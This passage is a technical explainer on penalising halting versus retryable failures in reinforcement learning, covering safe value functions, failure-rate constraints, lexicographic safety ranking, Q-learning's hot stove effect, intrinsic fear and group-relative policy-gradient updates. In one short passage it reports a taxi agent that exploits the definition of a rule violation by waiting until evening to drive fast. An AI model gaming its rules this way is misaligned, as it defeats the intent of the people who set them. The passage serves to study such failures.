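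The rarer a crash is, the larger the penalty needed to deter an agent from risking it. If a shortcut gains 0.1 in reward per episode but crashes once in a thousand episodes, the safer route earns more on average only when the halting penalty H exceeds 100.

A penalty that ranks every episode correctly can still be too small. With five attempts, c = 0.1, H = 2 and no penalty for timeouts, every crash-free episode outscores every episode with a crash. Yet the best plan, as worked out earlier, switches to the risky action for the last two attempts. The agent can only choose the probability of each outcome, and on the last attempt the risky action's 0.5 chance of success outweighs its 0.1 chance of losing 2. The careful action is worth 0.12 on that attempt and the risky one 0.46 − 0.1H, so careful is better only if H is above 3.4. Earlier attempts need a smaller H, because a crash also loses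 the remaining attempts. An H above 3.4 therefore makes the careful action best throughout, although 0.5 was enough to rank the episodes.

Some finite H is always large enough if the task has finitely many states and actions and at least one of the safest policies eventually finishes. In such a task, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state, and there are only finitely many policies of this kind. Let δ be the difference between the lowest halting probability among these policies and the next lowest. Let Δ be the most task reward that a less safe policy can gain over the best of the safest ones. Any H above Δ/δ makes one of the safest policies best. Raising H further doesn't change which policy is best, because the safest policies all have the same halting probability.

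When an agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, there may be no finite halting penalty H large enough to stop it from taking risks. Suppose a robot picks a speed x, gains x in reward, and crashes with probability x², which incurs the penalty H. Its expected value is x − Hx², which is highest at x = 1/(2H). At H = 10, the best speed is 0.05 and the robot crashes in one of every 400 episodes on average. A larger H lowers the best speed but never to zero, because a small enough increase from a standstill always gains more reward than it loses in expected penalty.

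### Discounting, delay and the minimum penalty

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a similar result for controllers of physical systems, assuming discounted rewards and no randomness. A state is *viable* if some controller could avoid failure forever from there. A robot that has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor is no longer in a viable state. They prove that, with any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal controller that starts in a viable state avoids failure and performs the original task as well as any safe controller can. The proof requires an upper limit T_f on the time between leaving the viable states and failing.

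For a system that moves in discrete steps, a sufficient penalty is anything above

p* = [ R_U(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f).

R_U is the highest reward for a step in a doomed state. R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead to a viable state, R_in is the lowest reward for an action that does, and V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under safe control. The bracket compares the most an agent could collect on the way to failure with the least it would get by staying safe. Dividing by γ^(T_f) compensates for discounting, which shrinks the penalty the longer it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, the bracket is multiplied by 8 for a delay of 20 steps and by 194 for a delay of 50.

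The researchers calculate the minimum penalty for the robot on the shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. Driving from the edge to the far end takes 5 units. If rewards shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, the minimum penalty is 4.4 for a fall that lasts 1 unit and 39 for one that lasts 3. As discounting disappears, these minimums approach 6 and 8, which are the 5 that the robot loses by driving to the far end plus the 1 or 3 that it gains by falling. Without discounting, a delayed failure therefore needs only a slightly larger penalty than an immediate one.

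However, weaker discounting does not always lower the threshold, because ordinary penalties in viable states also count for more when the agent looks further ahead, which makes staying safe less attractive. In the shelf example, the minimum penalty for the shorter fall is 27 when rewards shrink by a factor of e every quarter of a unit. It drops to 4.4 when that interval is one unit, then climbs back towards 6 as the interval gets longer.

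The minimum penalty depends on the task's own rewards as much as on the delay. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances. Any positive penalty for failure was enough when the only reward was 1 for reaching the right orbit. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, some doomed states earned reward and the minimum penalty rose to 111. When they instead penalised high speeds and use of the thruster, some viable states became unattractive and the minimum penalty rose to 136. The speed penalty has the same effect as a higher retry penalty c in the running example.

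The result also extends to retryable failures, which do not end the episode. Ruling these out completely takes a larger penalty than ruling out halting failures, because the agent can go on collecting reward afterwards. Graded penalties instead penalise retryable failures less, so the agent may still risk them when the expected reward is high enough.

Massiani and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the theorem also holds in systems with randomness, provided some controller can always avoid failure. If some risk of failure is unavoidable, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task. Their proof also does not cover neural networks, whose estimates for safe and unsafe states influence one another.

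For tasks with random outcomes, Tasse and colleagues proposed the Minmax penalty in *ROSARL* (2023) and proved that it minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states. Its size depends on the environment's *diameter*, roughly how long it takes to get from one state to another, and its *controllability*, roughly how far the agent's choices affect the chance of ending up somewhere unsafe. These have much the same roles as Δ and δ above, because long routes allow larger differences in reward and weak control means smaller differences in failure probability. The designer seldom knows either quantity, so the method estimates the penalty during training from the agent's value estimates. Tasse and colleagues report safer policies than those from popular constraint-based methods, in small tabular tasks and in continuous control tasks.

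### Hopeless states

If the agent can avoid a halting failure only by retrying for ever, the safest policy never finishes, and no finite penalty H can make that policy the best one. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies problems with *dead ends*, which are states from which the agent cannot reach the goal. The usual theory of stochastic shortest paths assumes that the agent can reach the goal from anywhere, so it does not cover cases such as an aeroplane that may crash in a storm.

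One of their models gives dead ends a finite penalty, H, which works like the penalty for quitting in the running example. If an action succeeds once in a hundred attempts and the penalty for each failed attempt, c, is 0.1, persisting has a value of 1 − 9.9 = −8.9. The agent should therefore quit at H = 1, even though it would certainly succeed eventually, and persist at H = 10. In a true dead end, it should quit at either value of H.

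Another of their models makes the penalty infinite. Every policy with some chance of reaching a dead end then has the same infinite expected penalty, so the model ranks policies first by their probability of reaching the goal and then by the cost of getting there. Kolobov and colleagues show that a high enough finite penalty leads to a policy that is also optimal under the infinite one.

Agents often can't tell whether a task is impossible or they have just been unlucky. Suppose a task is impossible with probability 0.5, and otherwise the careful action succeeds with its usual probability of 0.2. The risky action is not available, and the agent has no limit on attempts. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible, which lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed. The agent should quit once that chance falls below c/(c + 1 + H), the threshold found earlier by comparing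 trying with quitting. With c = 0.1, it should quit after six failures if H = 1 and after fourteen if H = 10. If the task is impossible, the larger halting penalty therefore leads to eight more futile attempts.

A time limit can remove any reason to halt. In a state where success is impossible, with N = 5 attempts left, a retryable-failure penalty of c = 0.1 and a halting penalty of H = 1, halting at once returns −1. If timing out carries no penalty of its own, failing five times returns only −0.5, so the best policy is to use all five attempts.

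In the running example, the halting penalty H has to exceed Nc for every crash-free episode to outscore every episode with a halting failure. But an episode of five futile attempts is also crash-free, and quitting counts as a halting failure. So if the timeout carries no penalty, any H above Nc makes futile retrying outscore quitting.

Lowering H below 0.5 would make the agent quit, but would also make crashes cheaper. Raising c above 0.2 would work too, but the agent would then lose more for every honest failure in tasks it can complete. The designer can instead change the score for the timeout:

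| Scoring of the timeout | Five futile attempts | Quitting at once | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending with no penalty | −0.5 | −1 | Waste the attempts |
| Ending with a penalty of 1 | −1.5 | −1 | Quit |
| Truncation, with −1 for what could follow | −1.5 | −1 | Quit |

Quitting at once is better here only if the timeout penalty is above 0.5. But in solvable tasks, the penalty brings back the late risk-taking described earlier. Truncation avoids this problem because the value of what could follow is −1 in a hopeless state and positive in a promising one. However, it works only if the learning algorithm's estimates distinguish the two states. If the estimate for a hopeless state is still 0.60, five futile attempts appear to be worth 0.10, and quitting looks even worse than it did when timeouts had no penalty.

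### Limits on the failure rate

Instead of setting a price for crashes, a designer can set the highest acceptable crash rate η and ask for the policy with the most reward that stays within it. A task with such a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*. One common way to solve it is to replace H with a multiplier λ that the algorithm adjusts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(q − η)),

where q is the measured crash rate and α is a step size. If the agent crashes too often, λ rises, and if it crashes less often than the limit allows, λ falls. The designer no longer has to work out the exchange rate, and can state the requirement in terms that people outside the project understand.

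The best policy under a limit may have to choose at random. Suppose c is 0.1 in the running example and the designer accepts a crash in 5 per cent of episodes. The best policy then chooses at the start of each episode, playing risky throughout with probability 0.3 and careful otherwise, so that it crashes with probability 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. No fixed penalty singles out this mixture. When λ is below 1, the risky policy is best, and it crashes more than three times as often as the limit allows. When λ is above 1, the careful policy is best and never crashes. When λ is exactly 1, all mixtures of the two are equally good, including those that break the limit. During training, λ can swing back and forth around 1, causing the policy to switch between risky and careful.

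Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example and conclude that a penalty alone cannot reliably express a tolerance for some risk. Their theorem applies only when the tolerance is zero. The multiplier method also requires an estimate of the crash rate, so the agent must crash often enough during training to provide one.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, compared two constrained methods, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and PPO-Lagrangian, with their own approach on three simulated running robots. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, and PPO-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to it. Each constrained method had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. SafeExplorer has no such limit. When the robot leaves a safe region, a separate controller takes over and tries to bring it back upright, which turns most would-be halting failures into retryable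 ones. The table gives the average number of falls over a whole training run, with ten runs for each entry:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The constrained methods stayed within their limit on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy, but exceeded it on Ant and Go1. On Go1, a four-legged robot, CPO settled at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its limit. It fell more than twice as often as unconstrained PPO and earned a tenth of its reward. On Ant, CPO had about as few falls as SafeExplorer, but its reward was 1,153, compared with 2,698 for SafeExplorer.

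These results show that training can miss a stated limit. They are weaker evidence that constraints are worse than the alternative, because SafeExplorer had a recovery controller and the constrained methods did not. That controller must be trained first, and the robot falls during that training too. When Daneshmand and colleagues added those falls to the total for a single training run, SafeExplorer's advantage over plain PPO shrank from 43 times fewer falls to 2 times on Ant, and from 21 times to 2.8 times on Go1. On another robot, SafeExplorer with poor recovery controllers produced about three times as many falls as PPO. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which plain penalties also did better than CPO, so CPO's trouble on Go1 is not an isolated case.

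### Safety first, reward second

A designer can also avoid the exchange rate by ranking actions on safety before considering reward. Alcaraz (2026) does this in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow social and legal rules. The agent estimates each action's expected violations and expected reward separately. It keeps only the actions with the lowest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. This is called a *lexicographic* choice because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same.

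In one of Alcaraz's examples, an autonomous taxi can stop on the road for a customer, which is worth 100 but breaks a parking rule. It can also drive to a nearby parking space at 70 km/h, which is worth 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h is legal and worth 60, and driving at 30 km/h is legal and worth 40. The taxi chooses 50 km/h. It would still do so however much the rewards for the two illegal actions increased, whereas under any fixed penalty a large enough reward would make it break a rule.

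The drawback is that the smallest difference in safety outweighs any difference in reward. An action that never crashes and succeeds once in a thousand attempts beats one that nearly always succeeds on the first attempt but crashes once in a million. With c = 0.1, the agent would accept an average of almost 100 in retry penalties to avoid that one-in-a-million crash. Learned estimates are also never exact. Two equally safe actions may have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, as Alcaraz notes, and the agent then discards one because of an error in the third decimal place.

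Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance, so that the agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest. In a small grid version of the taxi task, an agent with no tolerance obeyed all the rules, while one with a tolerance of one violation cut across some pavement and earned more. The designer again has to choose a number, because the tolerance must be set. It limits how much safety the agent may give up at each choice, regardless of how much reward the agent gets in return.

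Even with safety ranked first, the agent can exploit the definition of a violation. In another version of the grid, Alcaraz removed the time penalty that applied before the taxi picked up its passenger. The agent learned to wait until evening, when the rules allowed it to drive fast.

Hopeless states are a problem for this method too. If quitting counts as a halting failure and the agent puts avoiding halting failures before everything else, it should never quit, however many attempts it has wasted. With a finite H and no time limit, the retry penalties would eventually outweigh the penalty for quitting, but under a strict lexicographic ranking the agent considers them only when choosing between equally safe actions.

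## How value-learning agents respond while they learn

At the start of training, the agent doesn't know how often each action succeeds, so it has to learn from its own attempts. A run of bad luck can make it abandon a good action before that action has ever succeeded. Value-learning agents estimate each action's value and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. How much bad luck it takes to make them abandon a good action depends on c and H. Policy-gradient methods, including the group-relative training common for language models, adjust action probabilities directly and behave differently.

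### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is the best-known algorithm of this type. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. After each action it does three things:

1. It notes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It adds to r the highest estimate among the actions available in s′, or 0 if the episode has terminated. The sum is called the *target*.
3. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target. The fraction it moves is the *learning rate* α.

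Without discounting, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

In the running example, suppose c = 0.1, H = 2, the learning rate is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero. If the careful action succeeds on the first attempt, the target is 1 and its estimate rises to 0.5. If it fails, the agent returns to the same state, where the best estimate is still 0, so the target is −0.1 and the estimate falls to −0.05. If the risky action leads to a crash, nothing follows, so the target is −2 and its estimate falls to −1.

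### How many failures the agent tolerates

Now remove the risky action, and suppose the agent already values quitting at −H. As long as the careful action has the higher estimate, a retryable failure produces a target of Q − c, where Q is the careful action's own estimate. The update becomes

Q ← Q + α(Q − c − Q) = Q − αc.

Each failure therefore lowers the estimate by αc. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches −H after H/(αc) consecutive failures, and one more makes quitting look better. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 and the careful action's usual success rate of 0.2.

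| c | H | Failures until the estimates tie | Chance of giving up before any success | Better in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 51% | Careful |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 51% | Quit |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.9% | Careful |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9% | Careful |
| 0.1 | 2 | 40 | 0.01% | Careful |

Under a flat penalty, H/c is 1 and the agent tolerates 1/α failures, whatever the size of the penalty. With a flat penalty of 0.1, about half of all agents would give up before their first success, even though careful is worth 0.6 and quitting −0.1. A smaller flat penalty lowers the success rate at which trying is actually worthwhile, but it does not prevent this. The number of failures an agent tolerates depends on H/c, although that ratio alone does not determine the best policy.

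The difference is greatest when success is rare, as it often is for an untrained agent. If one attempt in ten succeeds, trying is still better than quitting under either a flat penalty of 0.1 or graded penalties of c = 0.1 and H = 1. But the agent with the flat penalty has only a 27 per cent chance of seeing a success before it gives up, compared with 89 per cent for the agent with graded penalties. A single success then makes the agent persist longer. A success after two failures raises the estimate from −0.1 to 0.45, and with H = 1 the agent can fail another 29 times before the estimates tie.

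These figures assume that the agent already knows what quitting is worth. If it has to learn this, a halting penalty makes it more patient only after it has halted a few times. If its estimate for quitting also starts at zero, it quits right after the first failed attempt, because 0 is higher than −0.05. With H = 1, quitting once lowers the estimate for quitting to −0.5, and the agent goes back to the careful action until it has failed 11 times in all. Quitting again lowers the estimate to −0.75, and the agent returns to the careful action until the 16th failure.

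The learning rate matters as much as the penalties. Halving it to 0.25 doubles the tolerance to 40 failures. Many schedules reduce the rate over time, for example to 1/n on the nth attempt. The nth failure then lowers the estimate by c/n, so n failures lower it by c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) in total, which grows very slowly. The estimates tie after one failure under a flat penalty, but after 12,367 failures when H is ten times c. If the task is impossible, the agent has by then incurred over 1,200 in retry penalties to avoid a halting penalty of 1.

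### The hot stove effect

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value quits in every episode once its estimate for the careful action is below its estimate for quitting. It then gets no new information about the careful action, so an estimate that is too low stays too low forever. The agent does correct an estimate that is too high, because it keeps choosing that action and learning from the lower-than-expected rewards.

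Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. They argued that apparent risk aversion in people and organisations may simply come from repeating whatever has worked. The bias is strongest against risky and new options. In their analysis, slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are poor. The learning rate in Q-learning involves the same trade-off.

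The bias can appear even when the learner does not drop an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more otherwise. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative for 58.7 per cent of learners.

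The bias arises because the learner takes more samples after a good first average than after a bad one. A first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 in expectation after ten more samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the same bias occurs when the learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction towards each new payoff, as in Q-learning, provided the estimate starts at the true value. The bias also grows with the variability of the payoffs, so a rare but large halting penalty makes it worse.

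If c = 0.1 and H = 0.5 in the full running example, the risky action is better, at 0.68 against 0.60. If the agent crashes on its first risky attempt, the risky estimate drops to −0.25. If the careful action then succeeds on its first attempt, its estimate rises to 0.5, and the careful action would have to fail more than 15 times in a row before the agent tried the risky one again. The designer may not mind this mistake, because it makes the agent safer than the rewards require. A flat penalty that makes the agent give up on a solvable task has no such benefit.

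### When exploration cures it

The usual remedy is to make the agent sometimes choose at random. Under the common *ε-greedy* rule, it picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent that abandoned the careful action after three failures under a flat penalty of 0.1 still tries it on 5 per cent of turns. A fifth of those tries succeed, so the next success comes after 100 turns on average. At a learning rate of 0.5, this success raises the estimate from about −0.15 to above 0.4, and the agent resumes choosing the careful action.

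Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true values of the best policy with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/n on the nth update meets these conditions, but a constant rate of 0.5 does not, so the estimates keep moving up and down, and a long enough run of failures can make the agent stop preferring a good action at any time.

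The main proof assumes discounting. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks in which the agent will eventually reach an ending whatever it does. The running example meets this condition, but a task in which the agent can retry an impossible action forever does not.

Exploration therefore corrects the hot stove effect only if it never stops. Many training schedules reduce ε over time, and if it reaches zero while a good action has too low an estimate, the agent never corrects the mistake. But continued exploration also leads to repeated crashes when some failures are halting. An agent with three actions and ε = 0.1 takes the risky action on at least one turn in 30, and a tenth of those attempts end in a crash, however large H is. If an action's failures are all retryable, each failed random retry incurs only the penalty c, so exploration does the least harm where the designer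 has kept failures retryable.

### Small penalties as a guide to exploration

A retry penalty makes the agent less patient, but it can also help the agent find the goal in the first place.

Suppose a task takes 20 correct moves in a row. Each move is a choice between two actions, and the wrong one sends the agent back to the start. All value estimates begin at zero, and the only reward is +1 for reaching the goal. Until the agent reaches it, every target is zero, so every estimate stays at zero and the agent chooses at random. It needs about 2.1 million moves on average to reach the goal for the first time.

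If each wrong move carries a penalty c, the first wrong move at a step lowers that action's estimate below zero while the correct action's estimate stays at zero, so the agent doesn't repeat the error. It can make at most 20 wrong moves, one at each step, and reaches the goal within 230 moves. Any c above zero gives the same result, because only the ranking of the two estimates matters. But in tasks where the correct action sometimes fails, a larger penalty would make the agent give up on that action sooner.

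*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) established the general result for tasks without randomness, using a penalty on every action instead of only on errors. As Sowerby and colleagues explain, an agent that starts from zero estimates and receives a reward only at the goal may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. If every step carries a penalty of 1, the number of steps grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because the penalty leads the agent to favour actions it has not yet taken.

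Sowerby and colleagues tested this on a row of 60 states with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95. Q-learning learned faster with a step penalty of 1 than with a goal reward of 1, and using both worked about as well as the step penalty alone. The *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. A larger gap makes the best action easier to identify from imprecise estimates.

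In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) found that changing either the rewards or the initial estimates makes the search tractable. A starting estimate of zero is *optimistic* when all true values are negative, because any untried action looks better than it is. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to starting from lower estimates, which makes the agent cautious about untried actions. Subtracting a constant does the opposite.

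In a task that can end, however, subtracting a constant from each reward works like a step penalty and favours ending early. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) warns of this effect in the shift it uses to encourage exploration in Atari games. In the running example, quitting is one of the untried actions that the penalty makes attractive.

Optimism is also hard to maintain in a neural network. A table changes one entry at a time, so an untried action keeps its high initial estimate. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) points out that training a network on some states also changes its estimates for states the agent has never visited. The paper's method adds a separate bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

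### Penalties and resets on Mountain Car

Experiments suggest that step penalties can still solve an exploration problem when agents use neural networks. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) studied what happens when training returns the agent to the start at random moments. These resets are truncations rather than failures. They carry no penalty and cause no update, and the agent keeps everything it has learned.

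In one task, Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.98 and DQN, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network. They also extended the valley on the side away from the goal, which made the goal much harder to find by chance. They tuned the learning settings without resets, separately for each reward scheme, then trained 2,048 agents at each reset rate for 150,000 steps.

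| Valley | Reward | Effect of resets |
|---|---|---|
| Extended | +1 at the goal, 0 otherwise | Moderate rates speed up learning, very high rates harm it |
| Extended | −1 per step, 0 at the goal | Little difference, slight harm at the highest rates |
| Standard | Either | No benefit |

With the sparse reward, resets brought the car back from long, useless trips into the far end of the valley, so it reached the goal more often. Very frequent resets, however, interrupted the car before it could build up speed. Resets brought no further benefit when the task already had a step penalty, because both addressed the same difficulty. The penalty gave the agent something to learn from on every move, and the researchers conclude that exploration was no longer the main obstacle. The standard valley is shallow enough for the car to find the goal unaided. Every step carried the same penalty, so the experiment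 does not test graded penalties for different failures.

Another task in the same work, a large, windy version of the cliff grid, includes both penalised and unpenalised returns to the start. A fall has the usual consequences, while a reset sends the agent back without changing its estimates. Moderate reset rates sped up Q-learning without changing the route it finally learned. Lowering the discount factor did not speed up learning, but it changed the best route to a longer one further from the cliff.

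### Large penalties in a neural network

If an agent stores its value estimates in a table, a crash changes the estimate for one action in one state. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so a crash in one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

The usual training method reduces the squared difference between estimate and target, which makes each adjustment proportional to the error. Suppose a robot gives a value of 0.6 both to the edge of a drop and to a place a safe distance away, and each update at the edge moves that estimate a tenth of the way to its target and the safe place's estimate by 30 per cent as much. After one crash at the edge with H = 2, the estimate for the safe place falls from 0.6 to 0.52. With H = 100, it falls to about −2.4. The robot may then avoid a harmless place and, as with the hot stove, never collect the experience that would correct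 the estimate.

Some set-ups limit the size of these adjustments. The Mountain Car experiments used a *smooth L1* loss, under which an error of 100 affects a single update no more than an error of 1 does. This protects the other estimates, but the network needs many more examples of a crash to learn a penalty of 100, and crashes may be rare.

Designers can also introduce the penalty gradually. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that training with the intrinsic fear method was more stable when they increased a large penalty from zero over many episodes.

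### Forgetting rare catastrophes

A halting penalty that prevents crashes can later stop working. DQN agents store recent experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. When a policy avoids crashes, the old crashes eventually drop out of the buffer. The buffer in the Mountain Car experiments holds 10,000 steps, so the last crash disappears 10,000 steps after it happens. Later updates can then raise the estimate for the dangerous action until the agent crashes again. A larger H does not prevent this, because a penalty has no effect on updates once the crash has left the buffer. Keeping all past experience only slows the process, since crashes become an ever smaller share of the samples.

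Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise, and earns more per turn the higher it stands. The summit is at 1, and going past it causes a fall that ends the episode. The best policy is to go right below a certain height and left above it. A DQN agent learned to avoid falling early in training, but later switched to always going right. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

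Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model*, with its own permanent memory of danger. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, and estimates the probability F(s) that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe. The agent's target for an action then becomes

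r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where the *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent thus receives a warning some steps before the catastrophe, even if its replay buffer no longer contains one.

On Adventure Seeker, with a fear factor of 40 and a danger zone of five steps, all agents stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the width of the danger zone was crucial. With a short zone, some runs went well for millions of steps, but in the bad runs the fear model signalled danger only five moves before a failure, too late to recover. A zone of 20 steps worked better. Simply sampling the stored catastrophes more often did not improve on plain DQN.

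The method also earned more reward than DQN on three Atari games. It reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but not in Seaquest, where the agent scored higher while losing lives at about the same rate. In Freeway, plain DQN earned no reward in the time allowed. The player has three lives in each game, so the first two losses are retryable and only the third is halting. Lipton and colleagues labelled all three as catastrophes, which made the penalty flat.

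They also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear penalty. If rewards per step are between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then a policy that is best under a fully accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward per step. With a fear factor λ of 40 and a best policy that is in the danger zone 1 per cent of the time, the loss could be up to 0.4 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the best policy is almost never in the danger zone, which is not true for a player who gets the most reward near the edge.

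## How policy-gradient training turns penalties into updates

Policy-gradient methods make actions followed by higher returns more likely. The versions commonly used for language models compare each attempt with others at the same task. Training can therefore reinforce a failure despite its penalty, and in some groups of attempts the size of the penalty makes no difference.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

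The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. After an episode, the algorithm changes them for every action a that the agent took in a state s:

θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the policy, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. As in Q-learning, α is the learning rate. G is the return, b is a reference level called the *baseline*, and G − b is the *advantage*. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

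Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between an action that always returns −0.1 and one that always returns −1. It keeps a score for each action, and the gap between the scores determines the probabilities. With a baseline of b = 0, training lowers the score of whichever action the agent just took. Taking the milder action shifts the gap by 0.1 in favour of the worse one, and taking the worse action shifts it by 1 in favour of the milder one, so the average shift is 0.45 in favour of the milder action. With b = −0.55, the average return, the advantages are 0.45 and −0.45, and taking either action shifts the gap by 0.45 in favour of the milder one. This baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged and removes the variation between updates.

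This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the chosen action. The probabilities add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every return does not change the average update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) derives the result for language models, starting from a plain sum of rewards. The usual baseline is the value of the current state. Reinforcing a failure that returns −0.1 is not a mistake in itself, since the agent in the example has no better action available.

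In the same derivation, the update for an action uses only the rewards from that action onwards, because the action cannot affect earlier rewards. With c = 0.1, if the agent in the running example fails twice and then succeeds, its three actions have returns of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Estimating the value of each state usually takes a second neural network, which for a language model can be as large as the policy itself. Group-relative training avoids this. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples n attempts at the same task, with returns R₁ to R_n, and gives attempt i the advantage

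A_i = (R_i − mean)/sd,

where the mean and the standard deviation sd are those of the group. Every token in the attempt gets this same advantage. An episode with two failures and a success therefore has one return, 0.8, and if that is above the group's mean, training reinforces the two failed actions along with the successful one. The retry penalty lowers the score of the whole attempt without singling out the action that failed.

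Liu and colleagues argue for leaving out the division by sd, because it gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same result. They also object to GRPO's division by response length, because when the advantage is negative, it weakens the push against each token more in a long response than in a short one. If a crash after 100 tokens and a string of failed retries over 1,000 tokens have the same negative advantage, the push against each token in the retries is one-tenth as strong. Dividing by length therefore gives longer failures a smaller penalty per token even when the advantages are equal. When Liu and colleagues removed both divisions in training on maths problems, incorrect responses became substantially shorter.

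### Groups without an update

If all attempts in a group have the same return, each return equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Under a flat penalty, a group of eight failed attempts therefore gives no update, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100.

Such groups are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which used 16 attempts per task, nearly 45 per cent of groups contained no success early in training, and about 35 per cent contained none at the end. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) counted all groups with equal rewards, whether all right or all wrong, and found that they made up 30 to 99 per cent of each batch. Generating the attempts took about half of the training time in their preliminary tests, and much of that work therefore had no effect on the model.

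When every attempt in a group fails, graded penalties still produce an update if the failures are of different kinds. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, halts in 50 per cent and has one retryable failure in the other 49 per cent. With a flat penalty, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts produce no update, compared with only 0.7 per cent with graded penalties. But 92 per cent of groups still contain no success, so most updates only teach the agent to prefer one kind of failure to another.

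Even with graded penalties, a group produces no update if all eight attempts crash, or if every attempt fails five times and runs out of time. In longer episodes, however, the number of retries often varies between attempts, and the retry penalty alone then makes the returns differ.

### Eight attempts with graded penalties

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the running example with c = 0.1 and H = 1, and a time limit that carries no penalty stops each attempt after one turn. One attempt succeeds, three end in a retryable failure and four in a halting failure. Their returns are 1, −0.1 and −1 respectively, so the mean over the eight attempts is −0.4125 and the standard deviation is 0.677. The return for a retryable failure is above the mean, so its advantage is positive.

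| Penalties | Divided by sd | Success | Retryable failure | Halting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 1 | No | 1.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Flat, 1 | Yes | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| c = 0.1, H = 1 | No | 1.41 | 0.31 | −0.59 |
| c = 0.1, H = 1 | Yes | 2.09 | 0.46 | −0.87 |
| c = 0.1, H = 10 | No | 5.91 | 4.81 | −5.09 |
| c = 0.1, H = 10 | Yes | 1.16 | 0.94 | −1.00 |

With division, the graded penalties more than double the push against each halting failure, from 0.38 to 0.87. They also push the agent towards retryable failures, which it already produces three times in eight, whereas it succeeds only once. This helps an agent that halts so often that it rarely gets a chance to try again.

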